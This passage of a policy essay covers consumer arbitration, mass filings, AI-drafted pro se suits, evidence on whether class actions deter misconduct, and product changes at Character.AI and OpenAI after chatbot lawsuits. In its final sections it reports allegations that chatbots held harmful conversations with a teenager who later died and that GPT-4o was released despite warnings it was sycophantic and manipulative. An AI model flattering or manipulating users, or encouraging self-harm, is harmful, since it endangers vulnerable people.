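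If 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers then file similar claims within 90 days of each other, NAM groups them into batches of up to 50. Each batch has one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. For the 10,000 subscribers in the example, this changes the arithmetic completely:

| Claims against a company using NAM | Hearings | Company's fees before arbitrators' time |
|---|---|---|
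| Each heard separately, at NAM's mass-filing rates | 10,000 | $13.3 million |
| Batches of 50, each charged as one mass-filing claim | 200 | $270,000 |
| Batches of 50, each charged as one ordinary case | 200 | $456,000 |

OpenAI's terms don't specify which of the two lower rates applies. If each batch took an eight-hour day at $630 an hour, that would add about $1 million. The company's total cost would then be close to the value of the claims, so it would have much less reason to pay people just to drop them.

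Batching also helps claimants. A batch of 50 would share one $100 filing fee, or $2 each, and their lawyer could prove a common fact once for all of them. Under the terms, no batch has to wait for another, so the objection to delay in *Pandolfi* is weaker here, though finding 200 arbitrators could still take time. If someone successfully challenges the batching rule, their claim goes back to an individual hearing, for which OpenAI pays full price.

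With the fees reduced, a mass filing depends on what the claims are worth. The privacy suit against OpenAI that FKKS describes seeks $5,000 per violation, so 10,000 claimants with one violation each would be seeking $50 million, even if the cases were heard in batches. But if they all used the free service and an arbitrator enforced OpenAI's $100 liability cap, the total would fall to $1 million.

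### Do mass filings and AI drafting bring back the missing claims?

Mass arbitration is large enough to affect estimates of suppressed claims, but only in some years. In 2024, workers filed roughly 33,000 mass demands with the AAA, about 30,000 of them against one company. Estlund's method gives an estimate of 5,758 arbitrations a year, which is 2–5% of expected employment claims. Adding the 2024 mass demands would raise that share to 14–31%, if the expected number of claims has not changed since 2016. In 2025, workers filed 269 mass demands, which would return the share to about 2–5%.

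Consumers filed 104,556 mass demands with the AAA in 2025, across all industries, far more than the 411 consumer arbitrations a year that the CFPB counted in six financial markets in the early 2010s. That is still about a third of 1% of the 32 million people a year who were eligible for relief from class settlements in consumer finance alone. Law firms also choose claims that are easy to copy. The National Law Review's article points to privacy statutes that fix a sum per violation and apply to everyone who visited the same website. A person who lost a job because of an AI screening tool, or whose child was harmed by a chatbot, needs individual evidence, so their claim does not fit this approach well.

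AI tools might help people whom no law firm recruits. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million non-prisoner federal civil cases. The share in which someone had no lawyer had long been about 11%, but it rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The increase came in types of case that rely on formulaic documents, where a chatbot should help most. According to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, they counted an average of about 23,000 suits a year by people without lawyers from 2005 to 2022, then 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025.

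The rise in suits filed without lawyers coincides with the spread of chatbots, but Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the data can't prove that AI caused it. Shah and Levy also ran a sample of 1,600 complaints through software that detects AI-written text. According to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), it flagged 0.1% of complaints from 2019 to 2022, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. If 10.5% is right for all suits without lawyers in 2025, about 4,400 contained AI text, under a quarter of the increase since 2022. Either many people use AI in ways that leave no trace, for example to find out that they can sue, or something else caused much of the growth.

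*The New Pro Se* (2026), a separate study of about 2.8 million federal filings, found that success rates did not improve as filings increased. Courts dismissed the complaints flagged as AI-written more often and at earlier stages. These results may be due as much to who uses AI tools as to the drafting, because people with weak claims are less likely to find a lawyer.

Ombudsmen report similar pressure. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, rose 54% in 2025 to nearly 3,500. The office says chatbots are directing people to it. New inquiries rose only 19%. In the UK, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* estimates that AI wrote or heavily assisted up to a third of the replies to its initial assessments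 in a small sample of cases. The service does not yet consider this a major operational problem. Its figures cover the length and accuracy of replies in existing cases, so they are not evidence that AI has increased the number of complaints it receives.

Arbitration providers have not reported a surge comparable to the one in federal suits filed without lawyers. The AAA's mass filings fell in the year when those suits grew fastest, although law firms can now send it claims automatically through a software connection, according to its *Mass Arbitration Services*. The AAA's figures don't separate out claims drafted with AI.

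AI could help more people file outside OpenAI's batching rule, which applies to people with "the same or similar counsel". People who draft their own claims with a chatbot have no counsel. NAM's discount for mass filings likewise requires coordinated representation. If 10,000 users filed on their own, each would owe NAM $225 and the company would owe $1,785 a case, or $17.85 million, before any fees for hearings or the arbitrator's time. NAM might decide that users of one claims app were coordinated, but nobody has tested this. Few people will pay $225 to recover $100, so mass filing without lawyers seems more likely for claims of several hundred dollars or more.

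On current evidence, AI drafting only slightly weakens the prediction that arbitration clauses suppress claims. A chatbot can write the demand, but other barriers to claiming remain, including the filing fee. The roughly 18,000 extra federal suits a year are also few compared with the 120,000 or more employment arbitrations that Estlund's method suggests are missing. For claims that thousands of people share, mass filing weakens the prediction more.

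### What a company learns from a mass filing

Consumer mass arbitrations almost always end before an arbitrator examines the claims. Of the 6,360 individual consumer cases that closed in 2025 after passing the process arbitrator, 72% settled and fewer than 1% ended in an award. In 96% of the settled cases, the AAA had not yet appointed an arbitrator to hear the claim. The AAA's *Mass Arbitration in 2024* reports that consumer awards totaled $364,699 and averaged $10,131, which implies 36 awards. Consumers filed about 247,000 demands that year.

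Defence lawyers read these numbers as proof that the merits hardly matter. Skadden's *The AAA’s Infographic and the Continued Abuse of Mass Arbitration* (2025) argues that claimants' lawyers use the threat of fees to extract settlements. The figures are equally consistent with good claims that companies chose not to contest. Because nobody ruled on the claims, a company's own engineers may be the only people who could find out whether they were good, and a settlement doesn't oblige the company to ask them.

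The cost to the company can still be substantial. In the earlier example of an AI system that costs 1,000 people $1,000 each, suppose a law firm signs up 100 of them. Taking those claims to scheduled hearings at the AAA would cost the company $137,500 in fees, or $137.50 for each person harmed, compared with an expected cost of $50 originally. But the fees would be the same if each person had lost $10, or if the system had worked perfectly and the claims were mistaken. The fees therefore give the company a reason to change its terms, as Amazon did, but only a rough indication of which faults are worth fixing.

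The most useful information probably reaches the company before arbitration begins. Users identify the product they are complaining about on OpenAI's form, and thousands of notices about one feature would be hard to miss, but only OpenAI sees them. The AAA's yearly figures count demands by industry, with 42,299 in entertainment and gaming in 2025, and do not describe the faults behind them. Since May 2025 the AAA has been able to publish consumer awards with the parties' names removed, but there are few awards to publish, and a rival developer could not easily tell from them which product had failed.

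A settlement of mass arbitrations pays nothing to people who never signed up with the law firm that filed them, whereas a class settlement can pay every affected user and needs a judge's approval in open court. OpenAI's terms ban class actions but allow either side to take part in a class-wide settlement. A company facing an expensive mass filing could use such a settlement to settle with all its users at once. The AAA notes that some observers expect companies to go further and rewrite their arbitration clauses to permit class actions again.

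## Does blocking class actions change how companies behave?

If mass arbitration drives some companies back to class actions, their customers will gain a cheaper way to recover small losses. They may also suffer fewer losses, depending on how companies respond to the threat of a group suit. Finance scholars have tested whether investors value a company's protection from class actions, and economists and accountants have tested whether companies behave better when people can sue together. Very few researchers have compared the conduct of companies with and without arbitration clauses.

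### What the protection is worth to investors

*The Value of Class-Action Waivers* (2026), by James Fallows Tierney of Chicago-Kent College of Law, examines how investors reacted to news about the CFPB's 2017 rule against class waivers, which Congress repealed before it took effect. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's summary, Tierney chose eleven regulatory and legislative events between 2012 and 2017 that made the rule more or less likely to take effect. For each event, Tierney compared the share prices of 47 consumer finance companies that the rule could have affected with those of a control group. This method, called an event study, treats the difference as investors' response to the news.

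The 47 companies' share prices moved significantly differently from the control group's, generally in the direction expected if class waivers save companies money. The strongest reaction came when the Senate voted for repeal. Vice President Pence broke the tie, 51–50, just after 10 p.m. on 24 October 2017, according to Hinshaw's *U.S. Senate Joins The House To Eliminate The CFPB's Final Rule*. Such a close vote suits an event study because investors could not have been sure of the result beforehand. Tierney concludes that investors saw the protection class waivers give as a meaningful source of value.

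Consumer Finance Monitor reports the direction of these movements but not their size. A rough calculation suggests how large they might be. Suppose a card company is worth $20 billion and has 20 million accounts, and the rule would have cost it one dollar per account each year, in line with the CFPB director's estimate. If investors value a saving of $20 million a year at ten times that amount, repeal is worth $200 million, or 1% of the company. A vote that raised the chance of repeal from 50% to near certainty should have lifted its share price by about 0.5%.

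One company's shares can move that much on an ordinary day. Averaging 47 companies helps, but financial shares tend to rise and fall together, so any other good news for lenders on 25 October would have looked like a response to the vote. The Treasury had published its criticism of the rule two days earlier. Consumer Finance Monitor also concedes that investors may have been responding to the general regulatory climate.

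Even an exact figure for what the waivers are worth to investors would not show whether they encourage misconduct. A bank might earn $15 million a year from an unlawful fee but face class actions costing $20 million a year if customers could bring them. It would drop the fee unless it had a waiver, which would let it keep the $15 million at its customers' expense. Another bank might charge no unlawful fees but have to spend $15 million a year fighting baseless suits. A waiver would be worth $15 million to this bank too, but its customers would lose nothing.

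In *The Economics of Class Action Waivers*, a theoretical paper, Choi and Spier argue that a company's wish to block class actions matches society's interest in many settings and conflicts with it in many others. Tierney's result makes it harder to argue that the waivers are unimportant to the companies that use them. The lawyers who write Consumer Finance Monitor say that they pioneered the waivers in consumer finance, and that arbitration clauses containing them brought a "substantial reduction in class action lawsuits filed against our clients". A drop in lawsuits doesn't show whether the clients changed the conduct that led to them.

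### Does the threat of a group suit prevent harm?

Fitzpatrick (2022), in *Do Class Actions Deter Wrongdoing?*, argues that they do. Fitzpatrick, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has been an expert witness in dozens of class actions, and an endowment of the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' group, supported the review. The review separates specific deterrence, where a company changes after someone sues it, from general deterrence, where other companies avoid the same conduct because they fear a suit.

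Specific deterrence is easier to see. Fitzpatrick examined every class settlement in the US federal courts over two years and found that almost a quarter required the defendant to change its behaviour. In a group of overdraft fee cases, customers accused banks of processing card payments in whatever order produced the most fees. A customer with $100 who spends $10, $20, $30 and then $90 overdraws once. If the bank processes the largest payment first, the customer overdraws three times. Several settlements forbade the banks to reorder payments. SafeRent's settlement similarly changed its product.

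Critics reply that many of these promises are cosmetic. Fitzpatrick concedes this for suits over company mergers, where the usual promise to tell shareholders more achieved little, but found fewer than ten other examples in the critics' list. Some critics also argue that banks replace a forbidden fee with a new one. Fitzpatrick answers that the worst offenders would then have the highest prices and lose customers, which assumes that customers notice the new fees.

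The classic study of general deterrence is about bread. Block, Nold and Sidak (1978), in *The Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement*, modelled bakers who secretly agree on prices and must pay a multiple of the overcharge if someone catches them. For bakers who care only about average profit, the model reduces to:

**Expected profit = (price − cost) × quantity × (1 − penalty multiple × chance of being caught)**

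American law triples damages in private antitrust suits. If the chance of being caught were the same at every price, the bakers would either charge the full cartel price or not collude at all, depending on whether collusion was still profitable after expected penalties. Block and colleagues assumed instead that a higher markup is more likely to attract complaints. The most profitable price is then between the competitive price and the full cartel price, and it falls as the penalty rises.

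Suppose bakers can add up to 25 cents to the price of a loaf before customers stop buying, and each extra cent raises the chance of being caught by one percentage point. With treble damages, the most profitable markup is about 17 cents. If the penalty is a tenth as large, it is the full 25 cents. A small penalty may therefore have no effect on the price, even when there is a real risk of being caught.

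Block and colleagues tested the idea on white bread in 20 American cities from 1965 to 1976, using the markup over the cost of ingredients as a sign of collusion. As Fitzpatrick recounts, a larger enforcement budget at the Department of Justice began to lower markups only in 1972. Class settlements in the industry were almost ten times as large as government fines, and Block and colleagues concluded that most of the deterrence came from the private suits that followed a prosecution. Markups in neighbouring cities also fell after the government brought a case, which suggests that bakers watched what happened to others.

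The bread study covers one industry half a century ago, and a markup can change for reasons other than collusion. In 1978, Block and colleagues called their result on consumer class actions "more tentative". They also tested the effect of *Eisen*, a 1974 Supreme Court decision that made such actions more expensive to bring, and took the result as further support. *Eisen* is the closest thing in the study to a class waiver, but they labelled those findings preliminary. In the version they published later, they claim more cautiously that enforcement lowers markups when there is a credible threat of large damage awards.

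The bread study also casts doubt on whether regulators can replace class actions, because government action was effective mainly in combination with private suits. In consumer finance, the CFPB found few cases in which private class actions and government enforcement overlapped. Where they did, the private suit came first between 62% and 71% of the time, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen. Most of these private suits are therefore unlikely to have merely copied a regulator's work, though the order does not prove that they prompted the government's action.

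The Supreme Court's ruling in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) provided a better test because it changed who could sue for fraud without changing the definition of fraud. Investors who had bought shares on foreign exchanges could no longer sue under the main US securities law, so foreign companies with shares listed both in the United States and elsewhere had far fewer potential claimants. Naughton, Rusticus and colleagues (2019), in *Private Litigation Costs and Voluntary Disclosure*, found that these companies then volunteered less information to investors. They compared companies and countries that the ruling affected to different degrees, which makes a coincidence less likely. Fitzpatrick reports that a second study of *Morrison*, by Anywhere Sikochi, reached the same conclusion.

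In both *Morrison* and *Concepcion*, the Supreme Court left people's legal rights intact on paper but made them harder to enforce as a group. The cases differ in the conduct that lawsuits are meant to influence. A company withholding bad news can reduce its exposure to shareholder suits by publishing the news early, which costs little. An AI developer that wants to avoid suits over its chatbot might have to delay a release or remove a popular feature.

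Other changes in shareholders' ability to sue had similar effects. According to the American Accounting Association, Houston and colleagues compared companies' disclosures in the four years before and the four years after a 1999 appeals court ruling that made shareholder suits less likely. The companies issued fewer earnings forecasts after the ruling. Nevada companies also became less likely to issue forecasts after a 2001 change in state law reduced their legal exposure.

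The tone of disclosure may change as well as the amount. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Expected Shareholder Litigation Affect Corporate ESG Reporting?* (2024) introduces a study of how *Morrison* affected companies' environmental and social reports. After the ruling, the foreign companies with US listings used more optimistic words relative to pessimistic ones, according to The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*. More optimistic reports aren't necessarily false, but a reader looking for early signs of trouble would probably learn less from them.

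Another study in Fitzpatrick's review, by Nelson and Pritchard, did not depend on a court ruling. It compared companies at high and low risk of a securities class action between 1996 and 2010. High-risk companies disclosed more risks, updated their disclosures more often and wrote them more readably. The gap narrowed after 2005, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring every company to disclose such risks. The threat of a suit seems to matter most where no regulator requires the same conduct.

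Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal found that between 1997 and 2008, a securities class action against one company over manipulated earnings made others in the same industry or region less likely to manipulate theirs. This finding is the most relevant to arbitration, because companies can learn only from cases they hear about. Private hearings would weaken this effect even if the losing company paid just as much.

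The evidence is more mixed than Fitzpatrick allows. Fitzpatrick writes in the summary that the class action studies "all find the same thing", but the review includes one that found the opposite. Baginski and colleagues compared earnings forecasts in the United States and Canada and found more disclosure in Canada, where shareholders can sue less easily. Fitzpatrick reasonably gives this study less weight because the two countries differ in too many ways to control for. But accounting researchers remain divided on whether the risk of a lawsuit increases disclosure. Rogers and Van Buskirk found in 2009 that companies disclosed less after shareholders had sued them, perhaps because they had concluded that future plaintiffs could quote any forecast against them. Later researchers have disputed that result.

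Linda Mullenix of the University of Texas wrote in 2014 that arguments about the deterrent effect of class actions are "largely theoretical, conclusory pronouncements". Fitzpatrick replies that the theory is strong and that sceptics should carry the burden of proof. This is a poor answer, because a theory can predict the direction of an effect without predicting whether it is large enough to matter. The *Morrison* studies are a much better answer, because they make it hard to argue that companies ignore group suits altogether. But they do little to resolve Mullenix's doubt about harm to customers, where the bread study is the main direct evidence.

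### Would managers notice the threat?

Some sceptics think class actions punish the wrong people. Scott and Silverman (2013) argue that in shareholder suits, stockholders bear the cost of a judgment while managers, who may care most about this year's share price, make the decisions. They believe public exposure of wrongdoing deters managers more than the suit does. They say a company that discloses wrongdoing can expect to lose about 40% of its value, mostly through damage to its reputation.

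Fitzpatrick responds that companies can delay managers' pay or take it back, and that if managers ignored lawsuits because shareholders pay for them, they would ignore boycotts for the same reason. The 40% figure may strengthen the case for public lawsuits, since a lawsuit is one way wrongdoing comes to light. The interests of managers and shareholders are also closer at an AI company still run by founders who own much of it than at the large listed companies Scott and Silverman have in mind.

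Another objection is that companies can't avoid class actions they can't predict. Linda Simard of Suffolk Law School sent a questionnaire to the chief lawyer of every Fortune 500 company, asking about the class actions they had faced and whether they had expected them. According to Fitzpatrick, for some kinds of suit the lawyers reported a moderate or high ability to predict them more than 90% of the time. For suits based on a completely new legal theory, the figure was 25%.

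Simard's respondents could describe only suits that had happened. A company that foresees a class action and changes its plans in time avoids the suit, so the survey covers only cases where deterrence failed, often even though the company had foreseen the suit. Lawyers may also exaggerate their foresight, or understate it because admitting that they predicted the suit could suggest they knew the conduct was unlawful.

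Many suits against AI developers depend on legal questions that courts have not settled, such as whether a chatbot is a product. Going by Simard's figures, developers would have foreseen only a minority of the first suits. They have less excuse for not foreseeing later ones with each complaint that is published, because they can read what plaintiffs allege against their rivals and check their own products for the same faults.

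Research on other kinds of lawsuit gives only general support for the idea that the threat of being sued changes behavior. Fitzpatrick cites evidence that alcohol-related traffic deaths fell where bartenders became liable for customers who drove drunk, and most studies of malpractice and workplace injuries also suggest that liability reduces harm. Viscusi and Moore found that industries with higher product liability costs spent more on product research, but that the effect may fade or reverse when liability becomes very large. In a survey experiment by Cardi and colleagues, the threat of criminal punishment changed people's stated willingness to behave carelessly, but the threat of a civil suit did not. Their participants were individuals answering hypothetical questions, and a company with a legal department is more likely to calculate what a lawsuit could cost.

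### Companies with arbitration clauses and companies without

If class actions deter misconduct and arbitration clauses block class actions, companies with these clauses should behave worse than companies without them. In 2017 the U.S. Department of the Treasury pointed out that the CFPB, after years of study, had no evidence that companies without clauses treat their customers better or comply more closely with the law. The criticism was accurate, and research since then has added little evidence on the question.

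The most direct test, *Labor Standards Violations and Employment Arbitration* (Maffie 2019), compared wage and hour violations found by Department of Labor inspectors at 368 Fortune 1000 companies, some of which required employees to arbitrate. Contrary to what critics of arbitration expected, companies that used it had fewer violations and owed less in back wages. Maffie suggests that arbitration may be part of a wider system for dealing with conflict early, and not only a way to cut costs. This fits the higher grievance rates that Colvin found at workplaces with arbitration, if a higher rate means that workers there felt able to complain.

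Maffie's result is a correlation, and it has at least two other plausible explanations. Companies with large personnel departments may be more likely both to adopt arbitration clauses and to pay people correctly, in which case the clauses have no effect. Inspections may also miss more violations at companies with clauses, because many inspections start with a worker's complaint, and a worker who thinks the clause rules out all complaints may never contact the Department. Separating these explanations would at least require comparing the same companies before and after they adopted a clause.

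Maffie found fewer violations in federal inspections of employers with arbitration clauses, which is some evidence that they obey the law more carefully. But this is far from showing the 95% gap in grievances that would be needed to explain Estlund's missing claims.

Advocates for workers have tended to assume a link between arbitration clauses and misconduct. The National Employment Law Project's (NELP) *Forced Arbitration Helped Employers Pocket $9.27 Billion Owed to U.S. Workers* (2021) estimates the unpaid wages that workers never claim because of these clauses. Another edition of the calculation starts from a wage theft rate of 26% among low-paid workers with clauses. NELP thinks the true rate is probably higher, because the clauses give these employers less incentive to comply. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the calculation doesn't test it, and the total would be smaller if Maffie's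 result held for low-paid workers.

Researchers have had several chances to run a better test. *Concepcion* in 2011 and the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling for employers both suddenly increased companies' protection, and before *Concepcion* some states' courts had rejected class waivers that others accepted. Comparing companies in these two groups of states before and after 2011 would show whether complaints or violations rose where the protection was new. But studies of this period have mostly tracked arbitration and court cases rather than how companies behaved. *Privatized Justice* (Wintman 2021), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Chicago, analysed the AAA's employment arbitrations from 2012 to 2018 and found no significant change in how often employees won after *Concepcion*, though arbitrators dismissed more cases without a hearing. Neither result shows whether employers treated their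 workers differently.

The 2022 law on sexual assault and harassment claims offers a cleaner test because it limited companies' ability to block class actions rather than expanding it. It took effect immediately and covers class waivers as well as arbitration clauses (Davis Wright Tremaine, *President Biden Signs Bill Banning Mandatory Arbitration in Sexual Assault and Harassment*, 2022). Employers that had no such clauses before the law would make a natural control group. No published study appears to have used this change to test whether harassment fell. Counting formal complaints would not be enough, because the law could encourage more people to complain even as it reduced harassment. Researchers would need anonymous employee surveys from before and after the change.

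The nearest good evidence on safety concerns a different barrier to claims, workers' fear of being fired. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) studied American states that barred employers from firing workers for claiming injury compensation or reporting wrongdoing. Injuries fell substantially after states adopted this rule, and Johnson and colleagues attribute 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to its spread. Separate statutes against retaliation improved safety only where the penalties for employers were strong enough.

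Those findings are consistent with employers responding to expected cost, which depends on both the number of claims and the payment for each. The protection against dismissal could affect employers without increasing the payment for an injury because it made workers more willing to claim. An arbitration clause that discourages claims should have the reverse effect. But a fired worker loses far more than a worker who has to arbitrate, so the effect of a clause could be much smaller. The size of the payment also matters. If an AI company caps its liability at $100, removing its arbitration clause might bring more claims without giving the company much reason to prevent the harm.

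Secrecy could also affect conduct even if the number of claims stays the same. *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (2026) analyses contracts that stop employees from talking about their workplace. When such contracts are common, job seekers learn little from the absence of complaints about an employer. Treating workers well then attracts fewer applicants, so even good employers invest less in working conditions. Confidential arbitration might similarly weaken the incentive to make AI products safe, since a developer gains less from a safe chatbot if customers can't tell it from a dangerous one. Nobody has tested this for arbitration clauses.

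Workers might also demand higher wages, and customers lower prices, in return for accepting arbitration clauses. In 2023 Lisa Abraham registered a survey experiment, *Employees' Views of Mandatory Arbitration*, to ask 1,500 people what they would pay for a job contract without an arbitration clause. The registry lists no results. Ghodoosi and Sharif's participants thought no worse of companies that used the clauses, so there is little reason to expect strong pressure from customers.

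The next natural experiment may involve shareholder suits, for which the evidence of deterrence is best. In September 2025 the SEC changed its policy to let companies send shareholders' claims to private arbitration, as part of an effort to make it easier to go public. Few companies had done so by March 2026, according to CIO (2026). If more do, researchers could check whether those companies tell investors less, as foreign companies did after *Morrison*.

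## What do AI developers learn and change when they are sued?

A lawsuit can make companies fear the next case, and it can also reveal facts that their managers did not know or could no longer ignore. Families have been suing chatbot companies since 2024, long enough to compare what happened in court with what happened to the products. Lawsuits against hospitals and police departments provide a longer record.

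### What comes out at each stage

Megan Garcia, a lawyer in Florida, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with characters on Character Technologies' app, Character.AI.

A chatbot company already stores its users' conversations, so a legal complaint adds little about what the chatbot wrote. It can, however, tell the company that a user later died, which the logs do not record. It also reaches people who have never seen the logs, including rival developers. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that their complaint alleged OpenAI had the technology to stop dangerous conversations and used it to block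 requests for copyrighted material, but not conversations about self-harm. Any rival could read that and check its own product for the same gap.

The defendant usually responds by asking the judge to dismiss the case. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would then give a remedy. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Conway also declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution, though the law professor Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that she did so only "at this stage". Google and the founders had to stay in the case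 too, as the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law noted, which showed companies that supply or finance somebody else's chatbot that they might have to defend such cases too.

Disclosure of documents, which American lawyers call discovery, can reveal much more than the complaint does. Defendants may have to hand over records of design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments, and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that this can happen even in cases they go on to win. Plaintiffs in seven suits filed in November 2025 claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative (Fortune, 2025). Outsiders cannot check that claim without the internal records.

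A plaintiff's lawyers may see such records while the public does not. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that her lawsuit had uncovered more messages her son wrote in the minutes before his death. Her lawyers had read them, but she could not because the company claimed they were trade secrets.

At a trial, witnesses testify in public and a jury decides whose account to believe. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that a jury has already applied product liability reasoning to the design of an algorithm. Most cases never reach trial, and a settlement usually stops the flow of information at whatever stage the case has reached.

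The legal scholar Roy Shapira explains in *Law and Reputation* (2020) why the intermediate stages of a lawsuit matter. When the public hears that a product hurt someone, it seldom knows whether the company was unlucky, careless or indifferent. Internal emails and sworn testimony can show what senior managers knew and when, and customers and investors may react long before a verdict. Shapira also found that investigative reporters rely heavily on legal documents. In the earlier formula for a company's expected cost per harm, the cost of these reactions belongs in the last term, legal and reputational cost, and it can be large even where damages are small. The documents can also help a company's reputation, because they sometimes clear a company that the press had condemned.

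### What hospitals and police departments did with their lawsuits

An organisation can lose a lawsuit and learn nothing from it. In *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* (2010), the law professor Joanna Schwartz found that police officials rarely had much useful information about suits against their own officers. City lawyers handled the cases, the money often came from another budget, and nobody passed the details on to the officials.

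*What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (Schwartz, 2012) describes a few police departments that did review the lawsuits against them. The departments found allegations that had not appeared in officers' reports or civilians' complaints, and the case files often had more detail than internal investigations.

For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), Schwartz surveyed more than 400 people who manage risk, claims or quality in hospitals and interviewed 35 of them. Schwartz found that hospitals had become more open with patients, although many doctors and policymakers had assumed that fear of lawsuits makes hospitals hide their mistakes. Hospital staff used suits to discover unreported errors, to spot departments with unusual numbers of claims, and to teach from closed files. The respondents' job is to learn from claims, so they may have overrated how much their colleagues learned.

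The best-known example of learning from malpractice claims is in anaesthesia, where the American Society of Anesthesiologists has collected insurers' files on closed claims since the 1980s. Reviewers of more than a thousand of these files judged that extra monitoring equipment would have prevented nearly a third of the injuries. No single hospital had enough cases to reach that figure. The profession combined files from many insurers and published the results, which doesn't happen through a lawsuit alone.

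How much an AI developer learns from being sued depends partly on how it is organised. If the legal department keeps a complaint to itself, the people who train the model may know no more about it than the police officials in Schwartz's first study knew about the suits against their departments. Lawyers also have a reason to discourage engineers from writing down their concerns, because future plaintiffs can request those documents.

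### Does malpractice liability make patients safer?

Fitzpatrick's review of deterrence cites medical malpractice as an area where most studies suggest that liability reduces harm. A review in *JAMA* by Mello and colleagues (2020) found little evidence that it does. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with the risk of being sued, and the other five found only limited evidence of one. None of seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link.

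Zabinski and Black (2022) reached a different result in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*. They compared rates of preventable complications at hospitals in five states that limited damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005 with rates in states that made no such change. Safety in the five states gradually worsened. The delay is plausible, since a hospital would not dismantle its safety programme immediately, but it also leaves more time for other causes to affect the results.

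Lawsuits can also lead doctors to provide more care without helping patients. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over treatment in military hospitals, while their relatives can. Frakes and Gruber (2019) used this difference in *Defensive Medicine* and found that immunity from suits cut spending on inpatient care by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

Mello's review and the Zabinski and Black study are only loose guides to AI. Insurers pay most malpractice awards, and a study of New York hospitals found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. A doctor who hears about a distant lawsuit must also change years of habit, whereas an AI developer can change one model for every user on the same day. A single well-documented suit could therefore prevent more harm when the defendant is an AI developer than when it is a hospital. The chatbot cases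 are an early test of whether developers respond that way.

### The chatbot cases and the products, side by side

| Date | In court | Product change | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies, its founders and Google | Character.AI announces limits on sexual dialogue with minors the same day | Press reports of Sewell's death |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue the same defendants | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls | Texas's attorney general opens an investigation |
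| August–September 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI on 26 August | OpenAI publishes a safety post the same day and launches parental controls on 29 September | Federal Trade Commission inquiry and Senate hearing |
| October–November 2025 | Families' suits against Character.AI continue; seven more begin against OpenAI | Character.AI announces that under-18s will lose open-ended chat by 25 November | New California law; Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors |
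| January–February 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle five cases; a judge coordinates 12 suits against OpenAI | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages and retires GPT-4o | California's law takes effect |
| April–September 2026 | Victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sue OpenAI | OpenAI had told Canada in February that it would refer more accounts to the police | Press reports and Canadian ministers |
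| June–October 2026 | Florida, then eight other states, sue OpenAI | None yet ordered by a court | Meta's settlement with states over teenagers |

The two same-day announcements are weaker evidence of a suit's effect than they seem. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company introduced its first limits on sexual conversations with minors on the day Garcia sued. Character.AI must have been working on the limits already, since a safety feature takes more than a day to design and test, and the suit probably determined when it announced them. OpenAI's post on the day of the Raines' complaint was only a statement. The parental controls that followed a month later are better evidence of an effect, although regulators and senators had begun asking questions in between.

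Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat for under-18s was the largest change. Fortune reported in October 2025 that the company limited teenagers' chats until the removal took effect, starting at two hours a day, and introduced age checks. According to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*, the company credited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributed the decision to pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits. A company defending lawsuits has good reason not to name them as the cause, so leaving them out of its explanation is weak evidence that they played no part.

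New laws can explain only part of Character.AI's decision. California's law on companion chatbots, which the governor signed two weeks earlier, requires operators to make clear that users are talking to software, to have procedures for suicidal users, and to remind minors to take breaks, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. It does not require companies to stop talking to minors. A Senate bill from the day before the announcement would have, but it had not become law. The suits probably contributed, since Character.AI went further than the law required and faced claims over several children at once, but it is impossible to tell how much from one company's decision.

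In two other cases, companies made or promised changes before anyone sued. Meta restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers in August 2025, after Reuters reported on internal guidelines that had allowed romantic talk with children. In February 2026, within weeks of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI promised the Canadian government changes after press reports that it had banned the alleged attacker's account months earlier. The first families sued in April, accusing OpenAI of failing to tell the police about the alleged attacker, and people who were present at the school filed 30 more complaints in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). These suits cannot have caused the February promise, although OpenAI may have expected them.

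Separating litigation from the other pressures may also be artificial. Garcia testified to senators because she had sued, and reporters could quote her complaint. The suits therefore indirectly caused some of the effect of the hearings and press coverage, much as Shapira would predict.

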